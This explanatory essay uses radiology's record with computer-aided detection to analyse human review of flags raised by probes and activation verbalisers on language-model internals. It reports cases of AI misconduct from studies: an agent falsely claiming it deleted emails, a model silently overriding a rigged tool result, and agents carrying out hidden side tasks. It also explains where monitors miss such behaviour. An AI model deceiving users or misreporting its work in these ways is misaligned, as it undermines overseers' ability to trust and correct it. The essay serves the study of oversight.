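# What radiology's experience with computer-aided detection predicts for human review of machine-flagged model internals

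## How computer-aided detection works, and what its counterpart in AI oversight does

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks places in a medical image that may show disease, for a human reader to judge. Its best-known use is breast screening, in which radiologists search mammograms (breast X-rays) of mostly healthy women for the few cancers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system for mammograms in June 1998. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes a computer that points out suspicious regions to the radiologist after the first reading, so that fewer are missed.

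Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents, now use detectors in a similar role. These detectors check the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text for signs of trouble, such as a user preparing a cyberattack or a model deceiving the person it works for. People review some of what is flagged. Researchers have been measuring how machine flags affect radiologists' judgement since at least 1990, when the software was still experimental. Hardly anyone has measured this effect in people who review flagged model internals, so most expectations about those reviewers must be inferred from radiology.

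### From mammogram to biopsy

Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms contain a cancer, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. Readers miss some of those cancers because their eyes never settle on the spot, or because they see it and dismiss it as harmless. The designers of computer-aided detection (CAD) aimed mainly to prevent the first kind of miss.

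The software analyses the digital image and gives each suspicious region a score. A threshold then determines which regions the radiologist sees. One product, whose FDA clearance Innolitics summarises, uses a 10-point scale and displays findings that score 5 or more by default and the rest only on request. Choosing a threshold means trading missed cancers against false marks. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* points out that makers can tune CAD to catch nearly every cancer, but the software then also marks a lot of healthy tissue.

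The flag appears on the screen as a small symbol or outline, which radiologists call a prompt. Older systems generally used one symbol for microcalcifications (specks of calcium that can accompany an early tumour) and another for masses and distorted tissue. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, lists the mark's size and shape, its distance from the abnormality and the number of marks among the factors that can change how well clinicians perform.

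The radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, includes the mammogram of a 71-year-old woman with an invasive cancer. Four of 14 radiologists recalled her unaided, and 11 of 14 did so when they could see the software's outline and suspicion score. It also includes the mammogram of a 62-year-old woman without cancer, whom 12 of the 14 recalled unaided and 7 recalled with the software. These examples illustrate the tool working well and don't show how often a mark pushes readers the wrong way. Radiologists reject most marks, 97.4% of them in one study that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites.

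A recalled woman has more images taken and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for a laboratory to examine. A woman whose mammogram the reader passes as normal goes home until the next screening round, and any cancer diagnosed before then counts as an interval cancer. Schiaffino and colleagues also show an interval cancer. The original readers passed the mammogram of a 66-year-old woman as normal, although AI software outlines a mass in the same images. Four months later she found an unrelated lump, and follow-up tests revealed a 6 mm invasive cancer in the outlined area.

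The software has changed a good deal since 1998. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of five radiology societies, explains that in older systems engineers defined by hand what the program should measure, such as the shape, size or texture of a lesion. A classifier then turned those measurements into a score. With deep learning, engineers instead supply a large collection of images with known diagnoses, and training adjusts a neural network until its output matches those diagnoses, so nobody has to specify the useful patterns in advance. As a result, radiologists may have little or no insight into why a region scored high, whereas an older system used measurements that an engineer had chosen and could name.

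### Second look, first look, triage or replacement

Kunio Doi began working on CAD at the University of Chicago in the early 1980s, after attempts in the 1960s to replace radiologists with computers had failed. His group aimed to assist radiologists instead. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Medical Imaging*, Doi (2007) calls the computer's output a "second opinion" and concludes that an aid should be judged by how well the doctor performs with it, whatever the computer's score on its own. An aid can be worse than the doctor and still be useful if it catches things the doctor tends to miss and its errors are easy to dismiss. An early program from his laboratory caught about 85% of clustered microcalcifications and made an average of four false marks per mammogram. In an experiment published in 1990, radiologists still detected the clusters significantly better with the program than without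 it, which surprised the group.

In the oldest way of using CAD, the radiologist reads the images unaided, forms an opinion, then turns on the marks and looks again. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* adds the rule that radiologists must not drop a finding of their own because it carries no mark, since the software does not mark every suspicious area. If radiologists followed this rule perfectly, the marks could add recalls but never remove one.

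In concurrent reading, the marks are available from the start. This can save time, but the radiologist no longer forms an independent first opinion to compare with them. In on-request reading, the reader asks for marks only when they seem useful. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports laboratory experiments that treat these choices as separate conditions, because visually prominent marks may draw the eye before the reader has searched the image.

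In triage, software analyses images before a radiologist reads them. The FDA's *Product Classification* has a category for programs that identify or prioritise urgent images for review. In breast screening, triage can also determine how many radiologists read a mammogram. In one large Swedish trial, one radiologist read low-risk examinations and two read high-risk ones.

Software can also replace a reader, which makes most sense where two people normally read each mammogram. Single reading is mainly an American practice, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Elsewhere, two readers usually judge each case and an arbitration panel settles disagreements. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, on the Norwegian programme, considers replacing one of the two radiologists for all or part of the caseload. *Assessing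 artificial intelligence in breast screening* describes two versions of partial replacement. In one, the software serves as second reader whenever it agrees with the first human, and in the other only when both would pass the case as normal. If they disagree, a second human reads the case. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, sorts the recent studies into much the same groups: independent second reader, triage, and marks displayed during the reading.

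One British arrangement comes closest to reviewing flagged AI transcripts, because its review panel saw only cases that software had flagged and human readers had cleared. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, human readers first decided whether to recall each woman without seeing the software's output. If they decided against recalling a woman whom the software had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her case with the software's suspicious regions displayed.

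### From transcript to reviewer

Suppose a user pastes a program into a chatbot and asks how to get past its login check. The user may be an attacker, or the program's owner testing its defences. The language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. These activations correspond to the mammogram, but humans can't read them by eye.

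The simplest detector for activations is a linear probe, a small classifier that reduces the list to a single score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they built probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They take the activations from one layer near the middle of the model and average them over all tokens. If h is the resulting list of numbers, the probe computes

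score = w·h + b

and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Here w is a list of weights as long as h. The dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. The last term, b, is a constant that shifts every score up or down by the same amount. With only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. A threshold of 0 would flag this text and a threshold of 1 would let it through. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the calculation is the same.

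The weights come from contrasting examples. Kramár and colleagues collected attack requests and harmless requests, labelled them 1 and 0, and ran them through the language model to obtain their activations. A standard function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns each score into a number between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts w and b to minimise a penalty of −log p for each attack and −log(1 − p) for each harmless request, so a confident mistake is penalised far more than a hesitant one. If the harmless requests were all about recipes and holiday plans, a probe could separate the two groups by detecting any mention of computers. The researchers therefore included "hard negatives", harmless requests that closely resemble attacks, as legitimate security work and ordinary programming do.

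A probe can still fail on text unlike its training examples. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, partly because a dangerous paragraph in a document of many pages barely changes the average. Some of their better designs use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text instead. A tool could also use those scores to show a reviewer which passage triggered the flag, much as a prompt marks a suspicious area on a mammogram.

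Probes are attractive mainly because they take little computation. The language model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only the small sum at the end. A developer can run a probe on everything and reserve slower checks for doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues do this with two thresholds. Text below the lower one passes, text above the upper one counts as an attack, and a second language model judges whatever falls between. The combination missed fewer attacks than the second model did alone, with fewer than 10% of cases going to that model. This may be because the two make different errors. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier study, found that the errors of probes were uncorrelated with those of classifiers that read the text, which is the kind of complementarity Doi wanted between computer and radiologist. Neither result shows whether a *human* reader of the text would also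 make different errors from the probe.

Developers can also get a score from features. Researchers usually find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its weight shows how strongly it is present. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder needs no labelled examples of what a developer is looking for. But a person or another AI must then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and guess what it stands for. A developer can then set a threshold on a worrying feature and flag whatever exceeds it. If the guess was too broad or wrong, the flag's label will be misleading. Some concepts may also have no feature in the dictionary.

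Attention patterns show something else: the weights with which a model draws on each earlier piece of text when it processes the current one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give an example from Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve a sum with the help of a calculating tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Further analysis indicated that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and that when it wrote its reply it attended to that earlier answer more strongly than to the tool's result. Attention here helped to explain behaviour that testers had already noticed. (The "attention probes" in the work on Gemini are a different thing. They learn their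 own weights for combining tokens and do not read the model's attention pattern.)

The most readable of these tools is the activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. There is no list of correct descriptions to train it on, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a second model, the reconstructor, which receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original activations. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when the squared distance between the rebuilt and original activations is smaller. Both models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries of text so that the descriptions begin as readable English. After training, the reconstructor can recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations from the descriptions.

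That reward does not require a description to be true. The verbalisers made false claims about the model's input text at a substantial rate, for example naming a specific historical source when the text only discussed historical records in general. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes, which is hard for a reviewer in a hurry. A fluent sentence about what a model is "thinking" looks like an explanation, whereas a probe's score of 0.6 does not, so people may well find the sentence harder to disregard.

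A verbaliser can also feed a detector whose flags a person then reviews, as in computer-aided detection. To look for signs that Claude recognised a test without mentioning it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the verbaliser describe the activations at each, and had another model grade the descriptions. They flagged a transcript if any description received a positive grade. The procedure flagged two of 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Inspection showed that both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the procedure had probably detected that topic.

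### Counting right and wrong flags

Radiology and AI oversight use the same few measures to describe such outcomes. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) analysed 458,175 American examinations from 2011 to 2018 that used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. The table below gives the results, scaled to 10,000 examinations and rounded. The recalls are decisions by radiologists, but a detector's flags could be tabulated the same way.

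| | Cancer within a year | No cancer within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 58 | 772 | 830 |
| Not recalled | 8 | 9,162 | 9,170 |
| Total | 66 | 9,934 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases caught, here 58 of 66, or about 87% before the counts were rounded. Specificity is the share of harmless cases correctly passed, here 9,162 of 9,934, or 92%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, the remaining 8%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 66 of 10,000, or 0.66%. Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 58 of 830, or 7%. About 13 of every 14 recalled women therefore had no cancer. The 772 harmless cases that were flagged are false flags, and the 8 harmful cases that were not flagged are missed cases.

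All of these except prevalence change when the threshold moves. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines the AUROC more intuitively as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is convenient for ranking detectors, but a reviewer works at one threshold and cannot tell from the AUROC alone how many false flags will arrive there.

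### Automation bias

These numbers don't measure what the person does with the flag. Automation bias means giving a machine's advice too much weight, and Brady and colleagues warn that it may get worse when a radiologist is tired or a department is short of staff. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the bias into two forms. A commission error occurs when someone follows a wrong recommendation, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark. An omission error occurs when someone overlooks a problem because the machine didn't warn them.

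The two can occur in the same people, so experimenters have to count them separately. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* did so with 120 medical students, who prescribed drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated system. On the simplest tasks, correct alerts reduced omission errors by 38.3% compared with no alerts, while incorrect support increased them by 33.3%. The rate of commission errors on those tasks was 65.8%. These percentages come from students doing a simulated task, so they should not be applied to experienced radiologists or AI reviewers. But the experiment does show why an average over all cases would mislead, since the same kind of software improved people's performance when it was right and made them do worse than unaided when it was wrong.

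For someone reviewing AI transcripts, a commission error might mean suspending a legitimate security researcher, or reporting a model as deceptive because of a false description. An omission error could happen when a reviewer studies the highlighted passage of a long transcript and skims past a worse one further down, or when people open only flagged transcripts and so never see a problem that wasn't flagged. Reviewers may also come to trust flags too little, and dismiss a true one after seeing dozens of false ones. Radiologists have faced versions of all these problems, and researchers could check the outcomes against biopsies and later diagnoses. How far can the radiologists' record predict how people will act on flags raised from inside a language model?

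## The arithmetic of flags when the target is rare

The weight a flag deserves depends on how often such flags are right. When the target is rare, even a good detector's flags are mostly wrong.

Suppose a detector with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f checks N items, and the prevalence of harmful ones is p. It raises N·p·s true flags and N·(1 − p)·f false ones. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

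precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

This is Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simpler in odds, the number of harmful items per harmless one:

odds after a flag = p/(1 − p) × s/f

Here p/(1 − p) is the odds that an item is harmful before the detector runs. A flag multiplies those odds by s/f, the likelihood ratio. If p is tiny, s/f must be very large for a flagged item to be more likely harmful than not.

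*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a computer security paper, repeats Axelsson's example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false-positive rate. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Focusing on the low false-positive rate and forgetting how rare the disease is is known as the base-rate fallacy. The researchers ran into this problem with their detector for malicious commands, which produced far more false positives than they had expected. Overall accuracy hides the problem. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model can be 99% accurate on rare events without detecting any of them.

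### A thousand mammograms

Screening finds roughly 5 cancers per 1,000 women. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, for example, it found 115 in 22,673 examinations. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes an older software system that correctly marked 94% of the cancers the original screening had found and put at least one mark on 64% of normal mammograms.

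Of 1,000 women, the software marks 4.7 of the 5 with cancer and 637 of the 995 without, so its precision is 4.7/641.7, or 0.7%. A mark somewhere on a woman's mammogram raises her chance of having cancer only from 0.5% to 0.7%. Precision is even lower for individual marks. The researchers had set the thresholds to allow about 2.5 false marks per examination, or 2,500 per 1,000 women, which is more than 500 for each cancer marked.

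Newer software marks fewer mammograms. In *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*, Mayo, Kent and colleagues (2019) ran an older system and an AI-based one on the same 250 mammograms. The older system left 17% unmarked and the newer one 48%. But if software marked women at the newer system's rate, 520 of 1,000, and caught all 5 cancers, precision would still be only 1%. *Evaluation of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) in Screening Automated Breast Ultrasound* measured a similar precision. The software marked 348 of 846 women, and 3 of the 348 marked women (0.9%) had cancer.

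Roughly 4 to 7% of the women whom American radiologists recall turn out to have cancer, depending on the study. That is several times the software's precision, so a radiologist using the software would have to dismiss most of its marks to maintain that rate. A high dismissal rate is therefore not evidence that radiologists are ignoring the software.

### A million transcripts

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 language model transcripts are harmful. This prevalence is invented because nobody has published a reliable figure for ordinary use. The error rates come from *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested a probe for false claims in AI agents' reports to their users.

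| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 9,999 | 0.19% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 57 | 19,998 | 0.28% |
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 49,995 | 0.20% |

At the 2% setting, reviewers would receive 20,055 flags, and about one in 350 would be a harmful transcript, even though the probe's AUROC is 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. With the same detection and false-positive rates, 78% of flags would be correct in the test data, only because deceptive transcripts were much more common there (37 of 332).

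The stricter threshold lowers precision here, because going from 2% to 1% halves the false flags but removes two thirds of the true ones. A stricter threshold raises precision only if s falls proportionally less than f, which is usually the case. When it isn't, some harmless items are scoring higher than most harmful ones. The result could also be chance, since there are only 37 deceptive transcripts and the difference between 18.9% and 56.8% is 14 of them.

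The example is also only illustrative because Zhang and colleagues count hits per transcript but false alarms per turn (a step of the agent's work). Their transcripts average 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, a 2% rate per turn would result in flags on 28% of harmless transcripts, and precision would drop to about 0.02%. Turns in the same transcript resemble each other, so the true share of harmless transcripts flagged is probably between 2% and 28%.

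*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models, acting as monitors, can foresee an agent's unethical action. It requires a sensitivity of at least 75% and a precision of at least 70%, assuming that 8% of cases are harmful. None of the models it evaluated met both conditions. By the formula above, a monitor that just met them would have a false-positive rate of 2.8%. If only one case in 10,000 were harmful, the same sensitivity and precision would require a false-positive rate of about 0.003%, or three false flags per 100,000 harmless transcripts.

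### Adding a second stage

Developers can get closer to such rates by checking flagged items again. Suppose a slower check, such as another language model reading the text, keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 99% of the false ones. That leaves 51 of the 57 true flags and 200 of the 19,998 false ones, and precision rises from 0.28% to about 20%. At five minutes per transcript, reviewers would need 21 hours for the remaining 251 flags, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 20,055. About one in five of the transcripts they read would also be harmful, which matters because people tend to overlook targets they rarely see.

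The 99% assumption is fragile because it must hold for the harmless transcripts that the probe wrongly flagged, and these are likely to be the confusing ones, such as a transcript of a security engineer testing her own system. A check that removes 99% of harmless transcripts in general may remove far fewer of these. If it removed 90%, about 2,000 false flags would remain and precision would be 2.5%. A second stage also can't recover harmful transcripts that the probe missed. In the example it loses another 6, so the two stages together catch 51 of 100.

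### Looking for missed cases among unflagged transcripts

The probe leaves 979,945 transcripts unflagged, and 43 of them are harmful. A developer can estimate how many harmful transcripts the probe missed by having people read a random sample of the unflagged ones. One AI company does this with 5% of its unflagged activity. Here 5% would be about 49,000 transcripts, more than twice as many as the probe flagged, and they would contain on average about 2 of the 43 missed cases.

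Two cases are too few for a useful estimate. If reviewers found exactly 2, the developer would multiply by 20 and estimate 40 missed cases, which is close to the truth. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 144 missed cases. Since the probe caught 57, that corresponds to a miss rate between 8% and 72%. There is also an 11% chance that the sample contains no harmful transcripts, and even then the developer could not rule out that the probe misses half of all harmful transcripts.

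These figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If they mistook one in every 1,000 harmless transcripts for a harmful one, the sample would yield 49 false discoveries alongside the 2 real ones, and the estimate of missed cases would rise to about 1,000.

Reading transcripts that scored just below the threshold is more productive. By the benchmark's figures, all 43 missed cases lie between the 2% and 5% settings, in a band of about 30,000 transcripts. But this works only for harm that the probe partly detects. A new kind of harm could score near the bottom, where only the random sample has a chance of including it.

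Medicine has a related difficulty, because doctors usually do definitive tests only on patients who already look ill. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, avoided it in an experiment with chest X-rays. They had only 324 patients, so five specialists could diagnose every one, whether or not anyone had suspected illness.

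### How a rational reader would use a flag

A reader also has her own evidence from the image or the text. If it is independent of the detector's evidence, she can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds by both likelihood ratios. The absence of a flag also has a likelihood ratio, (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is below 1 for any detector that beats guessing. So an unflagged item deserves somewhat less suspicion than one that no detector has checked.

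How much a flag or its absence changes the odds depends on the threshold. A mark from the older mammography software multiplies the odds of cancer by only 1.5, but the absence of any mark divides them by about 6. At the probe's 2% setting, a flag multiplies the odds by 28, while the absence of a flag only cuts them to a bit less than half.

Suppose a reviewer reads a transcript and finds it 1,000 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. With one attacker per 10,000 transcripts and no detector, the chance that the user is an attacker is 9%. If the probe flagged the transcript, the chance is 74%, and if it didn't, 4%. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a person should act when the odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If letting an attacker continue is five times as bad as suspending a legitimate user, the reviewer should act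 above odds of 1 to 5, or a chance of 17%. She should therefore suspend the user only if the probe flagged the transcript. Changing her decision because of a flag is therefore not in itself automation bias.

This calculation seems to conflict with the rule that radiologists must never drop a finding because it carries no mark. Part of the explanation is that the 94% sensitivity applies to cancers that human readers had found. Of 49 cancers that surfaced between that screening and the next, the same software had correctly marked only 16 on the earlier mammogram, though some of the others may not have been visible yet. For hard-to-see cancers, a missing mark is therefore much less reassuring than the calculation suggests. The rule also guards against readers giving a missing mark too much weight.

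Psychologists describe the same problem with signal detection theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* explains that a person's accuracy depends on how well she can tell two states apart and how much evidence she demands before saying yes. The usual model treats the evidence as a number that follows one bell curve for harmless items and another for harmful ones. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is d′. The reader says yes when the evidence exceeds a cutoff. A flag should lower her cutoff, and the absence of a flag should raise it.

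*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the best cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the curves, as ln(β)/d′. When both kinds of error cost the same, β is the odds that the item is harmless, given what the detector did. Unequal costs multiply β by a constant. Subtracting the best cutoff after a flag from the best cutoff after no flag gives

gap = ln[ (s/f) ÷ ((1 − s)/(1 − f)) ] / d′

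Prevalence and the consequences of errors shift both cutoffs equally, so they don't affect the gap between them. For a reader with a d′ of 2, the gap should be 1.1 standard deviations with the mammography software and 2.1 with the probe. A reader gives the detector too much weight if their gap is larger than this and too little if it is smaller.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) cites several laboratory experiments in which people moved their cutoffs in the right direction but too little. In the paper's own experiments, people judged whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with advice from a machine that was right 93% of the time. Their performance came closest to the two least efficient of the seven strategies considered. One inefficient strategy is to settle every disagreement with the machine by a coin flip. Someone who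 is right 77% of the time alone would be right 85% of the time that way, compared with 93% by copying the machine and about 95% by weighting both sources properly.

In a later study, *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a similar task and fell furthest below the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable or the task was hardest. People lose little by ignoring a weak aid. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's performance, but an aid with 60% reliability did not. Neither study involved rare targets or trained experts, so the results may not apply to radiologists or people who review model internals.

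The calculation also fails if the reader and the detector respond to the same thing. A probe may flag a transcript because of a passage about breaking into a server, and the same passage may alarm the reviewer. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would then count one piece of evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a separate error from giving the machine too much or too little weight. In their model, a reader who double-counts can do worse with the advice than without it, while a reader who only underweights good advice still benefits from it.

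## Tests of the detector on its own

The sensitivities and false-positive rates in these calculations come from tests without a human reader. Researchers run the detector on items whose true status they know, then count the hits and false flags. Most of the published evidence on detectors for model internals comes from such tests. Radiology has similar tests of its software, but also later studies of people using it, which show how well the tests predicted its usefulness.

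### Cancers that readers had missed

CAD was meant to catch cancers that readers overlook, so an obvious test was to run it on mammograms where a reader had overlooked one. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) covered 1,083 cancers that screening had detected at 13 facilities. An earlier screening mammogram was available for 427 of them, and radiologists looking back could see the cancer on 286 of these earlier mammograms.

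Panels of radiologists judged the 286 mammograms without knowing the outcome, because a faint shadow is much easier to see for someone who knows that a tumour grew there. A statistical index of their verdicts classed 115 of the mammograms as warranting recall. The software marked the cancer in 89 of those 115 cases, or 77%. Burhenne estimated the original readers' sensitivity at 427/(427 + 115), or 79%. That estimate excludes cancers that surfaced between screenings, because every case entered the collection through a screening mammogram.

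Birdwell, Ikeda and colleagues (2001) described the missed cancers in this collection in *Mammographic characteristics of 115 missed cancers later detected with screening mammography*. Of the 115 lesions, 80 were masses and 35 were calcifications. Two experienced radiologists suggested why the original readers might have missed them, most often citing dense breast tissue for calcifications (12 of 35) and another, distracting lesion for masses (35 of 80). The software marked 86% of the calcifications and 73% of the masses. A mark could plausibly help a distracted reader by drawing attention to the missed lesion, unless false marks distract the reader too.

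Burhenne concluded that CAD could reduce the readers' miss rate by 77% without increasing recalls. The evidence on recalls came from 14 radiologists, who recalled 8.3% of women before their clinics installed the software and 7.6% afterwards. But these rates don't show whether the radiologists acted on the correct marks or dismissed them along with the false ones, because recalling every missed cancer would add only one or two recalls per 1,000 women, too few to notice in the overall rate.

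### From a correct mark to a recall

The 77% reduction assumes that a radiologist recalls the woman whenever the software correctly marks a cancer she would have missed. There are good reasons to doubt this. She may have seen the spot already and judged it harmless, and the mark gives her no new argument. It also looks the same as the hundreds of false marks that she has to dismiss for every true one. The potential gain is really a product of three factors:

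gain in sensitivity = share of cancers missed × share of those marked × share of those marks acted on

With Burhenne's figures, the first two factors are 0.21 and 0.77. If radiologists act on every correct mark, sensitivity rises by 16 percentage points, from 79% to 95%.

*Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) measured how often radiologists act on such marks. Eight radiologists read 300 film mammograms with and without CAD, including 66 with cancers that readers had missed in the clinic. On average, the radiologists ignored 71% of the correct marks. If the third factor is therefore 0.29 instead of 1, the gain shrinks from 16 points to about 5. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different studies, and radiologists in a clinic, where cancers are far rarer, may act on even fewer marks.

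An Italian experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003), had a similar result. It gave 19 screening radiologists 120 mammograms that the original readers had passed as normal. Thirty-one of the women had developed an interval cancer within two years, and in 11 of these cases the abnormality was clearly visible on the earlier mammogram. The software marked 10 of the 11. The radiologists caught these cancers in 50.2% of their unaided readings and 62.6% of their readings with CAD, so CAD reduced their misses by only about a quarter. The software averaged 1.06 marks per film and falsely marked 82% of the women without cancer.

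Marks can also lead radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise detect, which a test of the software alone cannot reveal. The software failed to mark 16 of the 31 cancers correctly. In 304 readings of these cases, the radiologists reported a suspicion of cancer 77 times without CAD and 31 times with it. They always read with CAD second, a week or two later, but ordinary inconsistency between readings is unlikely to explain a drop of more than half, because it should go in both directions.

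Ciatto and colleagues left these losses out of their main result, since the instructions for CAD forbid dropping a finding because it has no mark. They reported that detections rose from 190 to 248 out of 589 readings of women with cancer, but subtracting the 46 lost suspicions would leave at most 202. Most of the reported benefit therefore depends on radiologists following the rule, which these radiologists apparently did not do.

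### Why a high AUROC can go with low sensitivity

Another problem is that tests of probes usually give an AUROC as their main result, while a developer who can tolerate few false flags needs to know the sensitivity at a strict threshold. False-positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range that the AUROC covers, so a detector that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

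The AgentDecept probe is a milder case of this. Zhang and colleagues had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps under pressures such as an official-looking notice or a corrupted file. One agent used up its quota of queries, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted them all. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each transcript three times against the record of what the agent had done. The researchers then ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations.

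They trained separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording, and also tested a combined detector that flags a transcript if any of the three probes fires. The next table compares the measured sensitivities with those expected from the AUROC if the scores of deceptive and honest transcripts followed two bell curves of equal width.

| False-positive rate | False-claims probe (AUROC 0.979), expected | Measured | Combined detector (AUROC 0.943), expected | Measured |
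|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 18.9% | 46% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 79% | 56.8% | 57% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 89% | 100% | 72% | 74.4% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, both detectors do at least as well as expected, but at 1% they do much worse. Most deceptive transcripts seem to score high, though below the few highest-scoring honest turns. The comparison makes the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because the false-positive rates are per turn, not per transcript. The measured values are also imprecise because the test contained only 39 deceptive transcripts.

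Broader coverage can also lower a detector's catch rate. Each additional probe adds false flags, so all three probes in the combined detector need stricter thresholds to stay within the same limit on false flags. At a 2% limit, the combined detector caught 36% of deceptive transcripts, while the false-claims probe alone caught 57% of its narrower target. Nearly all the deception in this test consisted of false claims, so the extra probes could add almost nothing.

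Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these figures about reading a deceptive model's internals. First, the labels are another language model's verdicts, whereas radiologists can check theirs against a biopsy. Second, the activations come from GLM-4.7-Flash reading transcripts that Gemini models produced. The probe therefore detects how GLM-4.7-Flash represents deception in text it reads, and the agent's own activations might contain more or different information.

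### Probes against a language model that reads the text

A probe is worth showing to a reviewer mainly if it catches things that a check of the text would miss. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared probes with text checks in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of which contain a statement that the model had reason to know was false. The evidence is usually in the transcript itself, such as a tool result that contradicts the model's later statement.

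They then tested the probes on agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces. Every agent received an ordinary task, and some also received instructions to complete a hidden side task. After every step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and took the difference between the two scores. The subtraction cancels anything in the transcript that shifts both scores equally, such as an unusual topic.

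The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, only slightly higher than the 0.977 of the best language model judging the agents' actions from the text. But with thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3, across SHADE-Arena and a second test environment, BashArena. The advantage was smaller with other agents, but the best probe beat the text monitors at this threshold in every case.

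The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they saw neither the agent's system prompt nor its written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this setup because they expect future models' reasoning to become less informative. A developer who can still read that reasoning has a stronger alternative to the probe than the monitors in this experiment. Some commercial providers also blocked many of the requests, which made their monitors perform worse.

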